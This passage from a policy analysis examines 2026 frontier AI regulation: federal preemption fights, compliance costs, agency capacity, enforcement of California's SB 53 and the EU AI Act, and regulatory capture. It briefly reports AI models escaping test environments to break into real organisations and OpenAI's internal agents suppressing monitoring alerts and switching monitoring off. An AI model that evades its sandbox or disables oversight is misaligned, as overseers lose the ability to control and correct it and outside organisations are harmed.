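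The federal campaign has reached well beyond frontier safety. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A month earlier, a federal proposal singled out a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

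Political pressure helped stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. The bill, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that it considered burdensome. States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but lost their frontier AI laws. Manatt notes that the White House preferred existing agencies to a new federal AI regulator.

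The June draft offered a set of federal duties in exchange for the ban on state laws, and both would have expired after three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. According to Roll Call, it would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour groups opposed it too.

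Congresswoman Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte spent seven weeks narrowing the ban before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, that won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. In September the Senate's negotiators were still planning to override state laws. But in early December, Hashim and colleagues report, Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that, unlike the July bill, does not override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

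### Why preemption lost ground

The break-ins of summer 2026 made it harder to argue for suspending the only frontier safety statute in force. Democrats, many of whom opposed preemption, won both chambers of Congress that November.

Some Republicans also wanted to keep state powers. Fiefia unseated a state senator after the White House helped kill the Utah bill, and Maloy represents Utah in Congress. Gizmodo reported that in polls by the Tech Oversight Project, 56% of people in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken their states' AI laws. The group campaigns against preemption and the question used the word "weaken", so the true margins may be smaller.

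The Justice Department's priorities have also broadened. In November it created a task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). But the administration still demands preemption, and the president and much of the industry have less reason to accept new federal duties in a bill without it. The Institute for Law and AI suggested a compromise in June, when it opposed the draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

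### How much the state laws differ

In July 2025 the states' bills seemed to be diverging, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) took as a sign that the debate was not settled. New York has since adopted most of California's wording, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says New York's law harmonises with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, still finds some differences between the two laws.

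A developer can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one audit meets Illinois's requirement without breaking any other state's law. A developer can comply with several states' disclosure rules at once this way, but rules about the model itself might conflict. If one state required a safeguard that another prohibited, the developer would have to build two versions or leave one of the markets.

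The cost of complying depends more on what the laws require than on how many there are. Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on its framework and reports, $2 million on an audit, and $300,000 on separate filings and fees for each state after the first. Complying in three states would cost $5.6 million, or about 1.1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. Complying with one national law with the same duties would cost $5 million, saving $600,000. If all 50 states required their own filings, the total would rise to $19.7 million, but a shared form would avoid most of the increase.

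Londono's comparison with other technologies is a weak guide because state privacy laws apply to many thousands of businesses, some of them small, whereas frontier laws put their main duties on a few rich ones. The argument would be much stronger if dozens of states passed substantially different laws.

States are also of limited use for testing laws. They have helped Congress with drafting, since the federal bills borrow heavily from all three state laws. But it is hard to tell from their experience which law prevents accidents, because catastrophes are rare and a developer mostly uses the same precautions nationwide. It is easier to learn whether an auditor catches developers breaking their promises or whether an incident office receives useful reports.

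### When a second regulator helps

If a federal agency has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous lapse and a state office has a 50% chance, there is only a 15% chance that both miss it, provided their failures are independent. But both would depend on what the developer told them and would hire from the same small group of experts, so they would often miss the same things. A second regulator helps more if the federal agency knows about the lapse but has orders to leave the company alone, because a state attorney general answers to different voters.

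Something similar happened with mortgages in 2004, when the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from most state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019) compared national banks in states with and without such laws. After the exemption, the banks freed from state laws made more loans with penalties for early repayment, and some of their competitors loosened their terms too. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis. But lenders had thousands of customers who could complain to state officials, and a state AI office may get far fewer warnings.

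Adding regulators does more harm if each one can block a model's release. If a developer needed approval from two regulators, and each independently blocked 10% of safe models by mistake, 19% of safe models would stay off the market. This is a good reason to let several governments investigate and sue developers but let only the national government block a release.

Congress could also limit the number of different rules without abolishing state rules. Under the Clean Air Act, California can seek a federal waiver to set stricter vehicle emission standards, and other states may copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. The weakness is that the federal government controls the waivers, and in 2025 Congress and Trump revoked three of them.

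### What would settle it

A documented case in which a developer could not obey one state's law without breaking another's would greatly strengthen the argument for a single national rule. So would company accounts showing that most of the cost of compliance came from separate state filings rather than the safety work. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, so some of this evidence should appear within two years. The case for keeping state offices would be stronger if they received warnings that federal officials had missed or ignored.

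Until then, a federal floor is the better choice for disclosure, audits and incident reports, because the three states' laws are similar and no federal law yet serves the same purpose. If Congress displaces them anyway, it could at least keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty has taken effect and an agency is ready to enforce it.

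## Whether the agencies can do the job

Officials who enforce a frontier AI law must be able to tell a good safety test from a bad one. Few people can, and a developer can usually pay them far more than a government does. The officials also need access to the company's internal information, because even an expert who reads only what the company publishes will miss most problems.

### Staff, money and access

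Several of the agencies that carry out these laws also do a lot of other work, so their total size is a poor guide to how many of their staff work on AI. The figures below for California's Office of Emergency Services come from a California Senate budget paper.

| Body | Staff and money | How it gets information from developers |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 1,914 positions and $3 billion in the governor's 2026–27 budget, for all its work | Incident reports and confidential risk summaries |
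| California attorney general | Draws on the lawyers and investigators of the state's Department of Justice | Subpoenas, lawsuits and whistleblowers |
| New York's new office | Large developers will pay its costs once the law takes effect in January 2027 | Developers' reports, and any others it requires by rule |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Voluntary agreements |
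| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Formal requests and its own tests of models |

The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters, and almost three-quarters of its budget is federal money. Its cybersecurity staff probably handle the AI reports, since developers file them through a portal on the page of the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. They are well placed to understand a hack, but less so to understand a model that could help design a virus. The office has also recruited at least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues.

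That report lists how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Suppose five developers each file four reports a week, and an analyst needs two days to check each one. The office would receive about 1,040 reports a year and need nine or ten analysts. With only two, it could check about one report in five. It probably receives far fewer reports now because the definition of an incident is narrow, but the governor wants to widen it.

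New York's office should find it easier to pay for staff, because developers cover its costs. Its parent agency, the Department of Financial Services, has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. The office still has to find people who understand frontier models.

CAISI has some of those people but little money and no general power to demand access. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This work is useful but depends on the developer's consent. Britain started its own institute in 2023 with £100 million, more than ten times what Congress gave CAISI's predecessor.

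The AI Office has the strongest legal right to information. However, many of its staff promote AI research and industry instead of supervising models, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing.

California's agencies may soon have to do much more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November under which the state would write baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. To order a shutdown, officials might have to judge within hours whether a model was out of control, which takes much more expertise than receiving a report afterwards.

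Private verifiers could supply some of that expertise. In 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. But neither law requires developers to use private verifiers, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The state will also need staff who can judge whether a verifier is competent.

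### California's first year of enforcement

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at about the same time.

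The count will probably omit the year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in. The state said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Outsiders have accused OpenAI of breaking the law in other ways. In February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that the framework OpenAI had written for itself required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

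The group's second, simpler complaint is that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model, but did not do so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An official needs little technical knowledge to check whether a company has published a document it promised, so this would be a good first case under SB 53.

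Attorney General Rob Bonta has instead concentrated on the break-in. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

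On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit alleges that the company misled the public about safety and endangered it by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which Bonta calls a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes these claims and mentions none under SB 53. If the suit rests only on older and broader laws, California was able to bring its first big case against a frontier developer without its frontier AI law.

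OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Some of the evidence against it comes from its own disclosures. In October, for example, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

That discovery may come closer to SB 53's definition of an incident than the break-in did, if it involved deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

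### The Commission's questions

The AI Office could enforce the EU's rules from 2 August 2026, after the summer's first break-ins had become public. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it some documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One security question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

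The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU. The formal investigations Bloomberg reported on could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

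The AI Office took about ten weeks to decide that a developer's voluntary account was not good enough and formally demand more. No American agency has a frontier AI law that lets it do this. Neither the Commission nor California had publicly collected a fine under its frontier AI rules by 6 December.

### Does the EU law cover a test that went wrong?

Both companies' models escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the EU AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers them. Stanciuc writes that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

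The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. If the exemption excluded everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have very little effect. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

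The companies can reply that these duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines partly as someone who puts a model on the market. They would say that a model has no provider until it is released, so nobody owes the duties before then. On this reading, "development" means that a company selling a model must deal with dangers built into it during training, such as a hidden flaw, but the Commission may not supervise the laboratory.

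The answer may therefore depend on whether and when the company released the model. If the model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the exemption is hard to claim. If the company released it later, the Commission can argue that the escape was evidence of a risk the company had to assess. If the company never released it, the exemption looks strong.

The Act does cover testing in "real-world conditions", but this may help the Commission less than it seems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI intended its models to attack an invented company in a sealed environment, so an accidental break-in at a real company fits the definition poorly.

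Both companies sell other models in Europe and have signed the Code of Practice, so the Commission could avoid much of the dispute by examining only whether they considered what they learned from the escapes when they assessed those models. This narrower case would be safer to bring, but it would not establish that the EU can require a developer to seal its test environments. If the courts accept the companies' reading of the Act, only an amendment could give the EU that power.

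### What the companies have promised

An agency can enforce a framework only if the framework contains a definite promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

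Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
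| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which is encouraging because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Analysing risks is harder, since even the best practices combined score only 39%.

Other findings would worry a prosecutor more. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most also left themselves discretion over important decisions, for example by saying they "may consider" a pause, which would make it hard for an attorney general to prove that they broke a commitment.

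The scores do not show that the companies behave badly, because a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. They also applied standards that older industries developed over decades. Their study came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for later comparison but does not measure compliance with the law.

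Ziosi and colleagues write that how detailed frameworks must be is an open question for California. Unless the legislature amends the law, the attorney general would have to sue over a vague framework to settle it.

Even if a framework is detailed, agencies still need a way to check whether it is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, and finds an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and what anyone can verify. For example, someone who can only use a finished model cannot tell whether the developer had people's consent to use their data. Safety tests are also hard to verify, because a model's answers do not show which tests the developer ran or how many results it left out.

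### Fines measured in minutes

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would need at that rate to take in revenue equal to the maximum penalty under each law.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
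| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million each | About 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million a day | About 8 minutes for each day of violation |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, or about $2 billion | About 11 days |

The EU figure assumes a full year at the third-quarter rate. The actual maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company it would be a smaller share of revenue at the time of the fine. The FRONTIER Act's penalties accumulate, but a violation lasting a whole year would still cost only about two days' revenue.

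Fixed penalties fall hardest on the smallest companies they cover. A developer just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would need more than 17 hours to earn $1 million.

Suppose a developer could release a model a week early by skipping a test that its framework promised, and the extra week would bring in $13 million, which is 1% of Anthropic's weekly revenue. If California had a 50% chance of catching it and winning the maximum penalty for one violation, the expected penalty would be $500,000, so the developer would gain far more than it expected to lose. Under the EU's rules, even with a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about $20 million, which is more than the developer would gain.

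Larger penalties can make up for a small chance of being caught, which matters for agencies with few staff. California's legislature removed the audits from SB 53, which made violations less likely to be caught, and also cut the maximum penalty to a tenth of what it had been.

### Does publicity deter more than fines?

Defenders of the disclosure laws reply that a developer fears bad publicity and lawsuits much more than a $1 million fine. Events in the months after the Hugging Face break-in partly support this. On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bonta's demand for profits could also cost OpenAI far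 more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

But lawsuits of this kind can be very slow. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in homes, and other California cities and counties joined it in a public nuisance case. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A frontier developer would replace its models many times during a case that long.

Research on other industries suggests that bad publicity hurts companies much more for some kinds of misconduct than for others. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied American companies caught falsifying their accounts and estimated that damage to their reputations cost them more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, so there was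 little sign of a further loss from damage to their reputations.

The likely reason is that investors avoid a company that has lied to them, while customers keep buying from one whose pollution harms other people. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer system is more like the pollution. Publicity should work better when a developer deceives its own customers about safety, since they have a reason to leave.

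Publicity also works only if the public learns of an incident. The public first learned of the July break-in from the victim, not through SB 53's reporting system. Even when a developer reports an incident to California, the state's annual summary will not name the developer, so customers will not know which company to avoid. Naming the developer, once it has fixed any security flaw, would probably put more pressure on it than the current fine does.

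## Whether the agencies will be captured, and by whom

An agency with enough staff, money and legal power can still serve the wrong people. Regulatory capture occurs when an organised group steers a regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. Almost everyone in the debate over frontier AI accuses someone else of attempting it. Some critics blame the large developers, while others blame a small circle of philanthropic funders, or the investors and companies that spend heavily on elections.

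### How capture works

In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Part of his evidence came from state limits on truck weights in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more with the railways. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion in a critique of new technology laws.

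Industry capture happens because a few companies gain a lot from a bad rule, while the harm is spread across the public. Suppose a weaker testing rule saves each of five developers $50 million a year and exposes the public to $1 billion a year in expected harm, or about $3 per American. A developer has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists to get the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $3. A rich donor can get around this by paying people to argue for the public, but the donor then has a lot of influence over what they argue for.

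An agency can be captured without bribery if it depends on a company for information, because it may avoid offending that company. CAISI sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so if it publishes a result that embarrasses a developer, it could lose access to that developer's next model. The EU's AI Office faces less of this risk because it can demand information.

Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to work for, though the evidence on this is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents were of lower quality. But Ed deHaan and others (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who went on to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. An official who reviews frontier AI frameworks could be in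 the position of the examiner, who pleases a future employer by granting its patents, or of the lawyer, who can impress one by winning difficult cases.

Regulators can come to see the world as the industry does because they studied and worked with people in it and socialise with them. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is the hardest kind of capture to detect, since the officials sincerely believe what they say.

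### Telling capture from honest agreement

An official who agrees with a company may have been persuaded by a good argument. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore ask for three things before they call a regulator captured. The accuser must say what the public interest requires in terms that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry intended that shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

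Suppose developers complain about the cost of a rule that an outside inspector must check every test environment before a hacking exercise, and a state agency drops the rule. If trials had shown that inspectors found nothing, the agency was right to listen. But if inspectors had been finding open internet connections and the developers had quietly campaigned against the inspections, the agency looks captured.

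Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has made a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. The risk of capture, which people often cite as a reason to have no regulator for frontier AI, supports that conclusion only if the capture would be strong.

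Their definition concerns the regulated industry, but the same test works for a charitable funder or an investor.

### What the large developers have asked for

Some of the clearest evidence that a developer tried to shape a frontier AI law comes from Europe. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. *Time* magazine published the paper in 2023 and noted that the draft the European Parliament had just approved left out wording that OpenAI opposed. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper. This is good evidence that OpenAI meant to influence the law, and the policy moved in its direction. But it is hard to say that the public lost, because the final Act created separate duties for powerful general-purpose models, and these duties probably suit such models better.

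California's SB 53 may be another case of capture. In the summer of 2025, while business groups were lobbying against the bill, legislators removed its audit requirement, narrowed its definition of an incident and cut its maximum penalty by 90%. These changes moved the law towards the industry and arguably away from the public interest. The public record doesn't show how much of this the lobbying caused, since legislators also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. At worst this was weak capture, because California is still better off with SB 53 than with no frontier law.

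Stigler's theory works best when an industry wants one thing, but the frontier developers often disagree. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. More recently, Anthropic has disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. These disagreements give legislators more than one view from people who understand the technology. However, a company may also support a rule because it will hurt a competitor more than itself.

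Dickinson thinks technology laws usually have this result. New rules entrench the largest companies, which help write them and can afford to comply, so Dickinson would rely on courts and general laws instead. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is also sceptical of a central regulator but doubts that developers are the main danger. Ball argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that an AI regulator would face pressure from schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose work AI threatens. A bar association, for example, could ask the regulator to treat legal advice from a chatbot as a safety risk. A general AI agency would give these groups many more openings for such requests than laws limited to catastrophic risk.

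### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Because Anthropic had published its policy in June, readers can compare what it said in public with what it asked for in private more directly than is usually possible.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the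 department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Safety groups objected to Anthropic's draft bill within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

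The rules for the court also drew criticism. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is now, because it would stop state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

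Hashim credits Anthropic for some parts of the draft that improve on the FRONTIER Act's treatment of company security, failed containment and automated AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and answers a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft was a starting point for a few congressional offices, that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that its thresholds came from California law. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that the power to block needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody could meet it.

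Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power but thinks the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. That seems right for an emergency, since a model can do a lot of damage before a court rules. Anthropic's worry about abuse is also reasonable, because the Commerce Department had already restricted two of the company's models under export-control law, with little chance for the company to challenge the decision. Hashim thinks that experience shaped the draft.

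The missing standards for evaluators are harder to excuse. The draft was based on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published four months earlier, in June, which said that governments and industry should set standards for independent evaluators. The draft was also weaker on when the government could act. The policy said the government should be able to block or deter models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but the draft required an imminent risk.

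Anthropic's framework can therefore serve as the public-interest standard that Carpenter and Moss's test needs. By that standard, the draft moved towards the developer's interests, and Anthropic acted deliberately. But Congress has not adopted the draft, and criticism led the company to promise changes. This was an attempt to influence a law, and it has not led to capture so far. It does show that a developer known for supporting strict rules may ask for looser ones in private, and the public found out only because of a leak.

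### Amodei's November proposals and Sacks's charge

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published a much more demanding plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of the whole field. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could block training as well as releases.

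David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements imposed fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb but the makers of many small, customised models could not.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If a safety framework and an audit cost $5 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in about 40 minutes at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it. But a law can exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and meet a financial threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. If the November plan keeps those limits, it would cover few of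 the small models Sacks is worried about.

Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming start-ups made no sense for Anthropic because so many of them were its customers.

A better version of Sacks's charge concerns the developers just behind the leader. Suppose one company is six months behind Anthropic. If every new model has to wait 75 days before it can help build another, both companies slow down and the follower stays behind. If the wait applies only to models much stronger than any already in use, the follower can catch up while Anthropic waits. To judge whether the rule protects Anthropic, a legislator could check which kind of wait the bill requires.

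The same worry exists on the left. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition encourages recklessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to go public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of safety. VandeHei and Allen report, for example, that it recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Sacrifices of this kind are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although a delay is less risky for the company in first place than for its competitors. A developer that only wanted weak rules would also have little reason to propose letting officials stop its training runs.

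Sacks has financial interests too. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 449 AI-related companies among the investments of Sacks and his venture capital firm. He rejected the article's suggestion of a conflict of interest, and a spokeswoman said he had followed the government's ethics rules. Since then, the White House's AI task force has asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, which puts Sacks, an AI investor, in a position to shape the advice. Sacks's argument about small companies could still be right despite his investments, as could Amodei's argument about danger despite Anthropic's lead.

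### The funders behind the safety groups

A second accusation concerns the philanthropic money behind AI safety policy. Critics focus mostly on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Critics say it funds the think tanks that propose safety rules, the fellowships that place staff in government, and many of the experts whom officials consult.

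In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, later worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and in 2022 became head of RAND, a large research organisation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work that included AI. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers report on models above the 10^26 threshold that most US frontier laws now use.

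Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In 2024, the Commerce Department chose Paul Christiano to lead AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and then founded a research nonprofit that Open Philanthropy supported.

The circle also overlaps with Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

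The organisations deny that the money buys conclusions. RAND said its rules protected its independence, and Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied directing the fellows' work. Coefficient Giving has said Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic now sits in a nonprofit vehicle, so he would not profit from it. It also publishes most of its grants, which is how critics know about them. Supporters add that somebody has to pay for expertise on the public's behalf, because people will not organise to save $3 each.

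The evidence of intent is strong by Carpenter and Moss's test, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted governments to take catastrophic risk more seriously. Its money also plausibly changed policy. It is harder to show that the change was bad for the public. Some critics say it drew officials' attention from present harms, such as discrimination by AI systems, to speculative ones. That complaint was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, after a year in which models broke into real organisations.

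Safety groups quickly attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which they probably wouldn't have done if the funders were secretly working for the company. The more realistic danger is that many of the people advising governments share the same assumptions and so make the same mistakes. If the 10^26 threshold turns out to be a poor choice, for example, officials who all learned from the same few organisations may be slow to notice. The policy can still be reversed, however. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which suggests that these advisers have limited power.

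### Where the Carnegie report's contributors work now

In the notes to the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues give a small sample of how people move between these organisations, listing 13 writers and five advisers and where some of them have since gone.

| Contributor | Role in the report | Now at |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writer | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Adviser | OpenAI |
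| Stephen Clare | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | Writer | California Office of Emergency Services |

Cuéllar also helped lead the group that wrote the California Report, and another adviser, Mark Ghilarducci, used to run the Office of Emergency Services. So one fairly small group includes the people who proposed California's approach, those who advised on how to carry it out, those who work for the companies under it and those who help administer it.

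The report's advice doesn't look like a favour to Anthropic or OpenAI, since it calls for stronger evaluation and incident reporting, which would mean more work for developers. The notes disclose the moves to every reader and describe them as coming after the contributors' work. There is no sign here of a shift towards the industry, so the case fails the second part of the test.

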